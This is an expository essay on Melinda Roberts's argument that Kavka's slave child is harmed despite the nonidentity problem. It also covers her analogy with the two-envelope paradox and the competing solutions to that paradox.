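# Melinda Roberts on the nonidentity problem and the two-envelope problem

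## The nonidentity problem and what Roberts means by harm

The nonidentity problem in population ethics concerns acts that seem wrong because of how they affect future people, although those people would not have existed without the acts and have lives worth living. Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka made the problem famous in the early 1980s, and many philosophers concluded from it that an act can be wrong without being bad for anyone. Melinda A. Roberts, a philosopher at The College of New Jersey, disputes that conclusion in *The Nonidentity Problem and the Two Envelope Problem* (2009), a chapter in *Harming Future Persons*, a Springer volume she edited with David Wasserman. She argues that many of the best-known cases have a victim, and that philosophers miss this because they compare values of different sorts. She finds a related mistake in the two-envelope problem, a puzzle about swapping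 sealed envelopes of money. The chapter refines her argument in *The Non-identity Fallacy* (2007), published in *Utilitas*, about Parfit's depletion case, in which a community uses up natural resources at the expense of later generations.

### The slave child

Her main example comes from Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). A couple signs a binding contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave, in return for $50,000. In Roberts's version, they spend the money on a yacht, so no great good excuses their choice. The child, whom Roberts calls p, suffers as a slave, but p's life is still worth living.

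Kavka calls what the couple has done "outrageous", and the obvious explanation is what they did to p. This explanation runs into trouble because a person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm out of hundreds of millions, and which sperm reaches the egg depends on the exact timing and manner of conception. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, calls the dependence of our identity on the time of our conception the Time-Dependence Claim. Kavka speaks of the precariousness of existence, meaning that almost any change before a conception would have led to a different person or to none. Parfit asks how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Roberts adds that much smaller changes would be enough, such as having dinner at one restaurant rather than another. The time it takes to sign a contract would also be enough.

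For p, the argument then runs as follows.

1. If the couple had refused the contract and still had a child, that child would almost certainly have been someone other than p.
2. So a refusal would almost certainly have left p with no life at all.
3. A life worth living is no worse, for the person who has it, than never existing.
4. So signing the contract was not worse for p than refusing it. If anything, it did p a favour.
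5. Signing was not worse for anyone else either.
6. An act that is bad for no existing or future person is not wrong.
7. So the couple did nothing wrong.

Hardly anyone can believe the argument's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, which Roberts wrote, names David Boonin as one of the few philosophers who accept conclusions of this kind. Many more reject step 6. Roberts accepts step 6 and disputes the inference to step 4, the "no harm done" result.

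### The person-based intuition

Roberts calls step 6 the person-based intuition, or PBI; others call it the person-affecting intuition. Parfit's slogan for it was "what is bad must be bad for someone". The exact claim is that an act is wrong only if it is bad for at least one person who does or will exist. This is only a necessary condition for wrongdoing, so we can use it to show that an act isn't wrong, but not to show that an act is wrong.

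To show that an act is wrong, Roberts relies on a wider theory, the person-based approach (PBA), which combines PBI with further necessary and sufficient conditions. Under one sufficient condition, an act is wrong if some alternative would have given more wellbeing to at least some people who do or will exist, without giving less to any of them or adding anyone to the population. In Roberts's example, a woman who has just conceived declines a vitamin that would prevent spina bifida, and her child has the condition but also a life well worth living. The refusal is bad for the child, because the same child could have been healthy, so PBI does not imply that it was permissible. If taking the vitamin would have made nobody worse off, PBA implies that the refusal was wrong, even though the child has a good life.

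Roberts defends PBI mainly because it leaves people free not to have children. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, a couple's decision not to have a child isn't wrong merely because the child would have been happy, whether it would have been their first or their tenth. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) is still "pretty sure" that morality is neutral on producing an additional child.

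She also points to the law. Tort law ties wrongdoing to harm to somebody, and family law lets the state intervene between parents and children when the children are at risk. Roberts thinks a moral theory with the same structure could help judges in cases that the legal texts do not settle. This is weaker support for PBA, since she concedes that the law is a human product and that a good fit with it does not show PBA to be correct. Tying wrongdoing to harm also means that courts face the nonidentity problem. In "wrongful life" suits, a child with a serious genetic disorder sues the medical professionals whose negligence led to the child's birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that most courts have rejected these claims on "no harm done" grounds.

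The main alternative is an impersonal view, on which an act can be wrong even if it is not worse for any particular person. Total utilitarianism, the standard example, ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, regardless of who has it, so the couple did wrong simply because a free child would have added more to the sum than a slave. The best-known objection is that total utilitarianism implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes.

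### Harm as a comparison with what the agent could have done

Roberts grants her opponents' assumption that harm is comparative, meaning that to harm people is to make things worse for them. Other philosophers reject this assumption. Elizabeth Harman, for example, counts causing someone pain, disease or disability as harm even if that person could not have been better off. Roberts thinks suffering alone is not enough for harm, and she illustrates this with two operations. A surgeon does no harm by opening a patient's chest when nothing else will save the patient's life, however long and painful the recovery. But the surgeon does harm by performing the same operation, just as carefully, on a patient whom an aspirin would have helped as much.

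On Roberts's definition, an act harms a person if the agent, or group of agents, had an alternative that would have created more wellbeing for that same person. Philosophers put such comparisons in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might go. An act harms someone if that person has more wellbeing in another world open to the agent than in the world where the agent performed the act. In *Modal Ethics Part I*, a draft, Roberts (2016) calls such worlds accessible and excludes any that the laws of nature rule out. We can imagine people curing cancer with a snap of the fingers, but that future is not accessible to us, so we harm no one by failing to bring it about.

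This definition of harm makes PBI more precise. An act is wrong at a world only if it creates less wellbeing for someone who does or will exist there than the agent could have created for that same person at some other world.

Roberts's definition depends on what the agent could have done. A familiar rival is the "but for" test, which says that an act harms you only if you would have been better off without it. Roberts rejects this test with an example adapted from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A man shoots you in the arm, but he is so angry that he would otherwise have shot you in the heart. Without the shot in the arm you would be dead, so the test absurdly implies that he did you no harm. On Roberts's definition, he harmed you because he could have not shot you at all.

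The example is a good one, but her claim that it "clearly refuted" the test goes a little far, since some philosophers still defend versions of the test. The dispute matters a lot for Kavka's story. Suppose the couple wanted only the money and would have had no child without the contract. Under the "but for" test, p has no complaint and the inquiry ends. Roberts considers what the couple would have done irrelevant, because they could have refused the contract and had a child anyway. She still has to ask whether that child could have been p.

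Her definition implies that harm is nearly everywhere. In the 2007 paper, Roberts considers a child whom the charity Save the Children supports. People could have given more, so there is a sense in which they have harmed the child. She can accept this because, on her account, harm need not be wrong. Often the only way to do more for one person is to do less for another. A doctor with one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it will harm one of them whatever happens, but may still act as a good doctor should. To determine when harm is wrong, Roberts needs principles for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and the 2009 chapter does not supply them. In the 2007 paper she mentions one candidate, leximin, which puts the worst-off person first, then the next worst-off, and so on, but she calls it highly controversial. The lack of such principles matters little in Kavka's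 story, where the only thing to weigh against p's slavery is a yacht.

### People who never exist

A definition that compares worlds has to cover people who exist in some worlds but not in others. Roberts assigns never existing a wellbeing of 0. Suppose a couple decides not to have a child whose life would have been good, with a wellbeing of +50. That child ends up with 50 less than the couple could have given it. Suppose another couple has a child who suffers so much that its wellbeing is −50. This child also has 50 less than it could have had, since the couple could have had no child. The losses are equal, yet most people think that the couple with the suffering child did something terrible and that the childless couple did nothing wrong.

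Roberts explains the difference by whether the child exists in the world where the loss occurs. The suffering child does, so that loss counts in full, while the happy child's loss counts for nothing because it occurs in a world where that child never exists. In *Scholarship*, the annotated list of her publications, Roberts calls this view Variabilism, the name she used in her 2010 book on abortion.

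Roberts's account does not rank actual people above merely possible ones. A person is merely possible only relative to a world, and may exist at another. Roberts borrows Caspar Hare's example of merely possible dictators who commit genocide against merely possible people. The dictators do wrong, because their victims exist in the worlds where the killing happens. Losses to merely possible people can also affect what we may do in the actual world. If we could make ourselves still better off only by creating people to serve us as slaves, we are permitted to decline, partly because of how those people would have fared.

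Peter Singer and others have objected that one cannot consistently give weight to the suffering child's loss and none to the happy child's. Roberts's rule is consistent, but it specifies where losses count without giving much reason why they should count only there, and readers who don't already sympathize with Narveson's neutrality may not find one. David Heyd rejects a more basic assumption, that we can compare a person's existence with that same person's never existing. Without that comparison, there is no zero level from which to measure losses.

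The rule also prevents a defender of PBI from saying that the couple in Kavka's case did wrong by having p instead of another child. If they had refused the contract, some other child would probably have been born free, but that child never exists, so that child's loss has no weight. Roberts therefore has to find the loss in p's own life.

### Could not do better, or could not expect to

Whether p bears such a loss depends on whether the couple could have done better for p. Roberts thinks philosophers have conflated two kinds of case here.

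In a can't-do-better problem, no available act could have made the person exist and be better off. Roberts's example is a couple who have a child with Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder, when they could have had a healthier child only by having a different one. She agrees that the couple does not harm the child, but she doubts that they did wrong. If doctors could correct the gene in the embryo, the same child could be healthy, and the couple would harm the child by refusing.

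In a can't-expect-better problem, the same person could have existed and been better off, but was very unlikely to. The slave child case is one of these problems. No law of nature stopped the couple from turning down the contract and then conceiving a child at the same instant and in the same manner as they in fact did. The same sperm would have met the same egg, and p would have been born free. The odds against this were immense, and Kavka himself says only that it is "enormously improbable" that the couple could have produced the same child even by trying. Roberts compares a rescuer who has to break your arm to get you out of danger. The rescuer does you no harm, because the break was necessary. The "no harm done" argument treats p's slavery as necessary for p's existence in the same way, when it was only very nearly necessary. Roberts thinks the difference between necessary and very nearly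 necessary is much greater than most theorists have supposed.

If harm depends only on what could have happened, this is enough to show that the couple harmed p. But people must act without knowing how things will turn out, so many philosophers judge acts by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning $200 has an expected value of 0.01 × $200 + 0.99 × $0, or $2. Its actual value is what it ends up paying, either $200 or nothing. Even a winning ticket had an expected value of $2 at the time of purchase.

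The case against p's complaint rests on a comparison like the one in the two-envelope problem, with wellbeing in place of dollars. Before the couple acts, p's chance of being born free is minute, so their refusing the contract has minute expected value for p. But p's actual life, as a slave, has a value well above zero. Roberts objects to comparing that actual value with the expected value of refusal.

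## Why Roberts says the slave child is harmed

To judge that objection, we need to know which acts are being compared. In her chapter in *Harming Future Persons*, Roberts labels three. In A, which the couple chose, they sign the contract and take steps to produce a child. In B, they turn down the contract but still take steps to produce a child. In C, they have no child. C would have done nothing for p, so p's complaint depends on what B could have done for p.

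A and B are general descriptions, and the couple could have carried out either in countless ways. They could have signed more quickly or slowly and conceived a child a moment sooner or later. Roberts uses A* for the exact way they carried out A. Nearly all the other ways of signing, which she calls A**, A*** and so on, would have led to a different child or to none. So p owes p's existence to the physical details of A*, which put the right sperm in the right place at the right time, and not to the contract as such.

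B* is a way of carrying out B that copies this detail but leaves out the contract, so it would also have led to p, who would have been free. If the couple spent six seconds signing, then in B* they spend six seconds pretending to sign. Roberts writes that they could have performed B* "just as easily" as A*, since no law of nature ruled it out. This is right in the sense that B* takes no more strength or skill, but the couple could not have picked it out from the other ways of refusing, because they had no idea which timing would lead to p.

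Roberts uses made-up numbers for p's wellbeing, which is 100 as a slave but would be 200 if p were free and 0 if p never existed. If acts are judged by their actual value, the couple harmed p, because they gave p 100 when they could have given p 200. But Roberts takes seriously the view that right and wrong depend on expected value, since a theory based on actual value could condemn someone who made the best possible choice on the information available. She therefore tries to show that the couple also harmed p on the expected-value view.

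### Comparing actual value with expected value

Roberts supposes that, if the couple choose B, the probability that p will exist is 0.0000000001, or one in ten billion. The expected value of B for p is then:

0.0000000001 × 200 + 0.9999999999 × 0 = 0.00000002

p's life as a slave has an actual value of 100, which is five billion times as much. So it looks as if signing was far better for p than refusing.

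Roberts's own view rules out giving B* a much higher expected value than B in general on the ground that B* would have led to p. Under what she calls the calculation-prior-to-choice constraint, expected value uses only probabilities based on what the agent can grasp just before acting. Without this constraint, expected value could not help anyone decide what to do. Just before acting, the couple could not tell B* apart from the ways of refusing that would have led to someone else. As far as they knew, B* had about the same one in ten billion chance of leading to p, so its expected value was also 0.00000002. B* was p's best hope of being born free, so if A* is better for p than B*, no alternative was better for p than A*, and the couple did p no harm.

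Roberts has two replies. One is that the same method also gives the opposite answer. B* has an actual value of 200, meaning what it would have produced if the couple had performed it. Just before the choice, A* had a minute expected value, because the couple could not tell that A* would lead to p either. If we may set the actual value of one act against the expected value of another, B* is therefore far better for p than A*. But the argument for "no harm done" needed A* to be at least as good as B*, and both results can't be true. (Roberts finds the same kind of contradiction in the two-envelope problem.)

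A defender could object that B* has no actual value, since nobody performed it. Roberts answered a similar objection in her 2007 paper by saying that an act nobody performs can still have a definite value, namely the value of what it would have brought about. This seems fair for B*, which by definition matches A* in everything that led to p.

Her other reply is that the argument equivocates on "value", which means the wellbeing p got on one side of the comparison and the wellbeing p could expect on the other. Roberts compares this to measuring flour, where five sifted cups may not be more flour than four unsifted cups. Similarly, a winning raffle ticket was not a better buy than the next ticket on the roll, because both had the same chance of winning when they were sold.

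The equivocation is the more basic fault because it explains what went wrong with the method to produce the contradiction.

### Comparing expected values on both sides

Perhaps the defenders of "no harm done" meant only that signing gave p a better chance of existing than refusing did, and did not mean to mix the two kinds of value. If so, A could have the higher expected value for p, even though p would be better off free.

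Roberts replies that signing gave p no better chance. Suppose the couple know that they will sign and that they will have a child. They can then predict with some confidence that their child, whoever it turns out to be, will have a wellbeing of about 100. But they have no reason to expect that this child will be p. For all they know, A* is one of the countless ways of signing that will lead to someone else. Roberts doesn't calculate the expected value of A*, but she says that p's chance is very low for the same reason as with B*. If we use her one in ten billion again, the sum is:

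0.0000000001 × 100 + 0.9999999999 × 0 = 0.00000001

This is half the expected value of B*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Roberts now calls the probabilities a "wash" because p's existence was equally unlikely either way. The matter therefore depends on how well off p would be.

The mistake is easy to make because we hear the story after p's birth, and it is hard to calculate p's chances while ignoring the fact that p exists. It is also easy to confuse p with "the couple's child". The couple's child was almost certain to get 100 if they signed, but that description could have fitted any of an enormous number of people, each with a minute chance of being that child.

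Roberts holds that the couple could have harmed p even if they had no way of knowing who p would be. Similarly, a man who shoots into a crowd of shoppers may have no idea whom he will hit, but he still harms the person he hits.

Suppose the couple did know in advance exactly how they would carry out A, including that signing would take six seconds, and that this would bring p a step closer to existing. The probability that A* would lead to p would then be higher than one in ten billion. But they could use the same knowledge to pretend to sign for six seconds, which would raise the probability for B* by just as much. If both probabilities rose to one in a thousand, A* would have an expected value of 0.1 and B* would have 0.2.

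Roberts worked through the same reasoning in 2007 with the case of a woman who steals from a lottery jackpot and then draws the winning number. Her theft takes 20.73 seconds, and that timing helps make a man named William the winner of what is left. If she had not stolen the money, someone else would almost certainly have won. Even so, the theft did William no favour, because the thief could have stood there taking deep breaths for as long as she expected the theft to take. If she had planned with a stopwatch to take exactly 20.73 seconds, she could have waited exactly that long instead. If she had no such plan, the exact timing gave William no advantage that she could have counted in favour of stealing. So the theft did not improve his chances, and it made his prize smaller.

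Roberts does not think that honest people who run lotteries should imitate thieves, or that the couple had a duty to pretend to sign a contract. These acts matter only because they were possible, which shows that the theft and the contract were not needed to give William and p their small chances.

Roberts also considers objective probabilities, the real chances that an act will lead to p, whether or not the couple can know them. These chances are equal for A* and B* because the two acts have the same timing and manner of conception. If we call this chance q, all the comparisons are as follows.

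| What we compare | A* (p is a slave) | B* (p is free) | Better for p |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Actual value with actual value | 100 | 200 | B* |
| Expected value with expected value, just before the choice | 0.00000001 | 0.00000002 | B* |
| Objective probability on both sides | q × 100 | q × 200 | B* |
| Actual value of A* with expected value of B* | 100 | 0.00000002 | A* |

Only the mixed comparison favours A*.

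### When a risk becomes a harm

Roberts says that choosing an act with a lower expected value for someone puts that person at risk, and that the choice harms them only if the bad outcome happens. This avoids the odd result that such a choice harms someone even when things turn out well. If the wealthy man had changed his mind and freed p at birth, the couple would have put p at risk without harming p. In the actual story p is a slave, so the couple did harm p.

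In effect, her test has two parts. Some alternative must have had a higher expected value for the person just before the act, and the person must in fact end up worse off than they could have been.

Roberts cites some legal precedent for this in *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a Washington State case in which a late diagnosis of lung cancer allegedly cut a patient's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. The patient probably would have died anyway, but the court let the claim go ahead. The majority treated the case as a question about what caused the death, while a concurring opinion treated it as one about harm. The case supports Roberts only up to a point, because the late diagnosis reduced the patient's chance of surviving, whereas the contract reduced what p would get if p existed, not p's chance of existing.

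### Judging with hindsight

A more careful opponent could compare the expected values of A and B after p's birth, using everything we know by then, and still conclude that no harm was done. Roberts does not discuss this version in the chapter. We know that the couple signed and that p exists with a wellbeing of 100, so the expected value of A is now 100. But the couple never chose B, and we don't know exactly how they would have carried it out. The chance that their timing would have led to p is still about one in ten billion, so the expected value of B is still 0.00000002.

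Neither of Roberts's replies to the mixed comparison works here. "Value" means expected value given what we know now on both sides of the comparison. The contradiction does not arise, because it depended on giving A* the tiny expected value it had before the choice, and we now know that A* led to p.

Roberts could answer by pointing to B*. In hindsight, we know which timing led to p, so we also know that B* would very probably have led to p. Its expected value is now close to 200, so it beats A* again. The opponent therefore has to say that we should compare A with B in general and ignore B*, on the grounds that the couple could decide to refuse the contract but could not decide to refuse it in the one way that would lead to p. Similarly, someone without the combination to a locked safe can in one sense open it, since they can turn the dial to any number, but we would not blame them for failing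 to open it.

Roberts would count B* anyway. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she says that the agents had a way to make things better for the child, even if they could not have identified it. In *Why Wear Blinders?* (2019), a reply to Boonin, she argues more generally that we have to look at all the options an agent had just before choosing. In her example, Warren has put a single sperm and egg in a glass dish. Moments before fertilization, he adds a chemical that he knows will impair the resulting child, Percy. If he had not added the chemical, he would have thrown the contents away. Percy's life is worth living, so Percy is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Yet it is very hard to believe that Warren did nothing wrong.

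This is a strong example against asking only what would otherwise have happened. It does less to show that B* counts, because Warren knew he could produce a healthy Percy just by leaving the chemical out, whereas the couple had no such knowledge about p.

Roberts could also appeal to the calculation-prior-to-choice constraint, which excludes hindsight. She would not need B* for this, because before the choice, refusing in general gave p about the same chance of existing as signing did, with twice the wellbeing if p did exist. But her reason for the constraint is that expected value should guide choice, and after p's birth there is no choice left to guide. We often use later information to decide whether someone was harmed. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that all the evidence favours, and the patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Most people would say that the drug harmed the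 patient and that the doctor did nothing wrong. What the doctor knew determines whether the doctor acted well, but it doesn't seem to determine whether the patient was harmed. Roberts herself uses hindsight when she asks whether a risk has come true.

The best defence of the constraint is probably that PBI ties wrongdoing to harm. If hindsight could show that the couple did not harm p, then under PBI their treatment of p could not make signing wrong. They would escape blame because p turned out to be the child they had, which they could not have known when they signed. People who moved to expected value to judge agents by what they could know should not accept this.

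Roberts has a good answer to opponents who judge the couple by what they knew, but a weaker one to those who think that harm depends on how things turned out and that B* was never a real option. The second group can still say that the couple did not harm p, but they would then have to give up PBI or accept that the couple did nothing wrong.

### The winning lottery ticket

If harm depended on actual value alone, it would be far too easy to harm people. Suppose a friend has two raffle tickets, each with one chance in a hundred of winning $200. Your friend gives you one and throws away the other, which wins. Giving you the other ticket would have left you $200 better off, so on this view your friend harmed you.

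Roberts doesn't discuss this example, but her expected-value condition gives a more sensible answer. Before the draw, each ticket had an expected value of $2. At least between the two tickets, your friend had no option with a higher expected value than the one they chose, so they neither put you at risk nor harmed you. The same is true if your friend gave you $5 in cash and kept a ticket that went on to win.

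The condition does not excuse the couple in the same way. B* resembles the ticket in the bin, since nobody could have known that it was the lucky one. But if we think of every possible child as holding a ticket for existence, the couple knew when they signed the contract that it halved the prize on every ticket. That makes them more like the thief in William's lottery than like your friend.

Even with this condition, Roberts's test counts some surprising cases as harm. Suppose your friend keeps a spare ticket instead of giving it to you, and it wins. Before the draw, giving you the ticket had an expected value of $2 for you, and giving you nothing had an expected value of $0. You also end up with $200 less than you could have had. By Roberts's test, your friend harmed you. Roberts can accept this, just as she accepts that people harm a child by giving too little to Save the Children, because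 she does not think that all harm is wrong. But most people would say that your friend merely failed to benefit you, while the couple did something to p. Roberts's definition does not draw this distinction, since it depends only on how much wellbeing people have and how much they could have had. If the distinction matters morally, she has to account for it in her principles about when harm is wrong.

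## The two-envelope problem and how far the analogy holds

In the two-envelope problem, someone puts money into two envelopes, one with twice as much as the other, and shuffles them. You choose one and may swap it for the other before opening it. You have no idea which holds more, so it can hardly matter whether you swap, but a short calculation suggests that you should.

Call the amount in your envelope m. The other envelope is equally likely to hold 2m or half of m, so the expected value of switching is:

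0.5 × 2m + 0.5 × 0.5m = 1.25m

If you keep your envelope, you get m, so switching seems to be worth 25 percent more. After switching, you could use the same reasoning to switch back, and so on forever.

Roberts also derives a direct contradiction. If the other envelope holds n, yours is equally likely to hold 2n or half of n, so the expected value of holding is 1.25n, while switching gets you n. Holding is therefore better than switching, which is the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

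Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. If you switch, you gain $10 if you had the $10 and lose $10 if you had the $20. These are equally likely, so on average you gain nothing, and each envelope is worth $15 to you. The amount in your envelope, m, is $10 if you gain by switching and $20 if you lose, so gaining m and losing half of m are both changes of $10. Switching sounds like a good bet when you treat m as the same amount in both cases.

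Philosophers agree that switching is pointless here. They disagree about which step of the calculation is wrong.

### Roberts's diagnosis

The argument for switching compares the expected value of one act with the actual value of another, just as the "no harm done" argument does. Roberts could reject the comparison for that reason, but she thinks its defenders can restate it in terms of expected value alone. We can restate the proverb that a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush in the same way, because you are almost certain to keep a bird you already hold. Similarly, Roberts says, you are practically certain to get m if you keep your envelope, so the expected value of keeping it is also m. Switching still looks better, at 1.25m.

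But you are also practically certain to get n if you switch, so on Roberts's view the expected value of switching is n, not 1.25m. It can't be both, because n would then be larger than m, and you would know before choosing that the other envelope held more.

Her reason is that both amounts stay the same throughout the game. Once you pick an envelope, it is settled whether the other holds twice as much or half as much. So the probability that it holds 2m is 0 or 1, although you don't know which. The figure of 0.5 was correct before you picked, and the mistake is to keep using it afterwards. The philosopher Ed Gettier suggested this argument to Roberts without endorsing it.

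She contrasts the puzzle with two games in which switching is better. In one, the contents of the other envelope can change after you pick yours, so that whatever amount you hold, the other envelope is equally likely to end up with twice as much or half as much. If you have $10, the other envelope will hold $20 or $5, an average of $12.50. If you have $20, it will hold $40 or $10, an average of $25. Both averages are 1.25 times what you have.

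The other is her four-envelope game. The envelopes hold $5, $10, $20 and $40, and you choose between the middle two without knowing the amounts. If you pick the $20, the organizer adds the $40 envelope to the table, and if you pick the $10, the organizer adds the $5. You can then swap your envelope for one of the two on the table. You know that one holds twice as much as yours and the other half as much, but you can't tell which is which. The expected value of switching is therefore 1.25 times the amount you hold, so you should switch.

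Roberts draws here on *The Two-Envelope Paradox Resolved* (1997), by Timothy McGrew, David Shier and Harry Silverstein, and on Ned Markosian, who compared the puzzle with a game he called "doubles or halves". The 1997 paper describes a game in which someone fills your envelope first and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether the other envelope gets twice as much or half as much, and you should switch in that game too.

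### A settled fact can still be uncertain

These games support Roberts's view that 1.25m is the right answer to a different question, but not her explanation of why it is the wrong answer to this one. Suppose the coin in the last game landed an hour ago and the other envelope is already sealed. Its contents are fixed, but you should still switch, because for you the probability that it holds 2m is still 0.5.

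The four-envelope game raises the same difficulty. Roberts says that what you would get by switching is not yet fixed, since you could take either of the other two envelopes. But you might decide in advance to take the one on the left if you switch. Whether that envelope holds twice as much as yours is then settled, and switching is still worth 1.25m.

You have the same evidence about both envelopes, so you should think each equally likely to hold more. If you know that the chance that a given envelope holds more is either 0 or 1, and you think these equally likely, your own probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans 2025) treats probabilities this way, as degrees of belief.

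Roberts should agree, because in the slave child case her calculation-prior-to-choice constraint allows only probabilities based on what the agent can grasp. What the agent can grasp about the envelopes gives a probability of 0.5. In *Scholarship*, Roberts describes her approach to both problems as focusing on the information available to the agent at the critical time.

Her diagnosis is partly right, though. Suppose you know that the amounts are $10 and $20, and let m be the particular amount in your envelope. The other envelope certainly holds 2m if m is $10, and certainly holds m/2 if m is $20. So m can't stay the same while the other amount varies between 2m and m/2. But this is a reason to question what m stands for, not the probability of 0.5.

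### One letter for two amounts

McGrew, Shier and Silverstein locate the mistake in m, the amount in your envelope. Douven (2007) quotes their explanation in *A Three-Step Solution to the Two-Envelope Paradox*. If the two envelopes hold 3x in total, yours holds either x or 2x, but the calculation uses m for both as if they were the same amount. In their coin game, by contrast, your envelope holds the same amount whichever way the coin lands.

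Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, turn this into a general rule. You may safely calculate with an unknown amount if it has the same expected value in every case you distinguish, and if the payoff in each case is a linear function of it, such as double the amount or the amount plus 2. The money in your envelope meets both conditions in the coin game but fails the first in the two-envelope problem, because its expected value is half as large when yours is the smaller envelope as when it is the larger.

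The smaller of the two amounts does meet the test. If we call it x, each envelope has an expected value of 0.5 × x + 0.5 × 2x, or 1.5x, so there is no reason to switch. Roberts mentions this calculation in a note and finds it plausible, but she says a full solution must also explain what was wrong with 1.25m. Schwitzgebel and Dever's rule helps explain that, and it also explains why the coin game has no matching argument for holding. In that game, the amount in the other envelope fails the test because it is four times as large on heads as on tails.

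Douven objects that a shifting m can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the amounts differ by $1 instead of by a factor of two. Your envelope still holds a different sum depending on whether it is the smaller or the larger, yet the calculation gives the right answer:

0.5 × (m + 1) + 0.5 × (m − 1) = m

This shows that a shift in m isn't always harmful. Here m counts equally in both cases, so its high and low values average out. The shift is harmful in the original puzzle because we double m when it is small and halve it when it is large, so treating both as the same m exaggerates the gain relative to the loss.

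Ackermans makes a similar point about ratios. The ratio of the other envelope's contents to yours is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, so its expected value is 1.25. The expected ratio of your envelope's contents to the other's is also 1.25. These results don't contradict each other, but it is a mistake to conclude that you should switch whenever the expected ratio is above 1, because a ratio leaves out how much money is at stake.

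Ackermans also has a simpler diagnosis, which counts against Roberts's. An expected value generally does not equal an actual value that you haven't seen. With envelopes of $10 and $20, the expected value of holding is $15, but m is either $10 or $20. Roberts therefore mixes up actual and expected value herself when she says that holding has an expected value of m and switching an expected value of n. Her conclusion is also weaker than it needs to be. She says that we have no basis for preferring either envelope because we can't compare two unknown amounts, but we can calculate that both have the same expected value.

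### Amounts without an upper limit

None of these corrections resolves a harder version of the puzzle. Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, showed that some ways of filling the envelopes make switching seem better no matter how much your envelope holds. In his example, the smaller amount is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 4/27, and so on without limit. At each step, the amount doubles and its probability falls by a third.

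Suppose your envelope holds $4. The other holds $2 or $8, with probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, so its expected value is:

0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $8 = $4.40

This is 1.1 times what you have, and the same ratio holds for every amount except $1, in which case the other envelope must hold $2. So you would want to switch whatever amount you found. It seems to follow that you should switch without looking, even though you have no reason to prefer one sealed envelope to the other. Here m is a single amount, and the probabilities come from a properly defined method of filling the envelopes.

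An upper limit on the amounts would remove the problem. Clark and Shackel show in *The Two-envelope Paradox* that each possible gain from switching is then matched by an equally likely loss of the same size. Anyone holding the largest possible amount, for example, is sure to lose by switching. Broome's example has no limit, and the expected value of each envelope is infinite. Ackermans blames the step from "I would want to switch whatever I found" to "I should switch now", which looks obvious but can fail when expected values are infinite. Clark and Shackel think that appealing to infinity isn't enough, because switching is rational in a similar game they describe, which also has infinite expected values.

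Roberts sets such versions aside. This is fair for her purposes, because p's wellbeing has only three possible values and nothing in the slave child case is infinite.

### Comparing the two problems

Both arguments use an actual value where they should use an expected value, and both lead to contradictions. The act that looks better depends on whether we start from A* or B* in one problem, and from m or n in the other.

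Ackermans's simpler diagnosis makes the two mistakes more alike than Roberts's own does. Because Roberts allows m to be the expected value of holding, she has to look for a further error in the 0.5 probability. If we deny that m is an expected value, the error is simply comparing an actual value with an expected one, as it is in the slave child case. The cases still differ in that we know p's actual wellbeing when we make the comparison, but nobody has looked inside the envelope.

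Roberts says that the two arguments make opposite mistakes. The "no harm done" argument assumes that, before the couple choose, it is already settled that p will exist if they sign, though as far as they know almost any child could result. The argument for switching treats whether the other envelope holds more as an open question, when it is already settled. This contrast depends on her claim that a settled fact can't have a probability of 0.5. If we go by what the agent knows, you are as uncertain about the envelopes as you would be if nobody had filled them yet, so it isn't a mistake to treat the matter as open.

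The two problems also have different kinds of answer. Douven uses the envelopes' symmetry to show that you should be indifferent between them. If a colleague holds the other envelope and you both have the same information, you must both have the same expected gain from swapping. But whatever one of you gains the other loses, so that expected gain must be zero. No argument like this applies to p, whose two possible lives are not equally good. The envelope problem can therefore show that mixed comparisons are unreliable, but it can't show that refusing was better for p, because that depends on p's being better off free.

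### Which child is p?

Perhaps the closest parallel, which Roberts doesn't draw, is between the letters m and p. In the argument for switching, m seems to name one amount but stands for two. Similarly, p can shift in the "no harm done" argument from a particular child to whichever child is born.

Mahtani (2024), in *The Objects of Credence*, argues that our degrees of belief are always about things under some description. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet can be sure that Hesperus is bright but unsure whether Phosphorus is. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani argues that a person's prospects under a policy can depend on how we pick that person out. That paper concerns choices that do not affect who exists, but the point also raises a problem for Roberts.

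Before they act, the couple can think about "the child who will be born if we sign", a description that p fits. They know that this child is certain to exist if they sign and very unlikely to exist if they refuse. With Roberts's numbers, signing has an expected value of 100 for that child, and refusing has an expected value of 0.00000002. This comparison uses expected value for both choices and relies only on what the couple know before choosing, so the calculation-prior-to-choice constraint doesn't exclude it.

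But the couple can also think about "the child who will be born if we refuse", and for that child refusing is far better. If we assume that they will have a child either way, the results are:

| Child | Expected value of signing | Expected value of refusing |
|---|---:|---:|
| The child who will be born if they sign | 100 | 0.00000002 |
| The child who will be born if they refuse | 0.00000001 | 200 |
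| The child of one particular sperm and egg | 0.00000001 | 0.00000002 |

The first two descriptions lead to opposite answers, much as m and n do. Each guarantees the child's existence under one act and makes it almost impossible under the other. Describing a child by a particular sperm and egg favours neither act, since that child's chance of existing is about the same under either act. This resembles Schwitzgebel and Dever's solution, which replaces m with an amount that has the same expected value in both cases.

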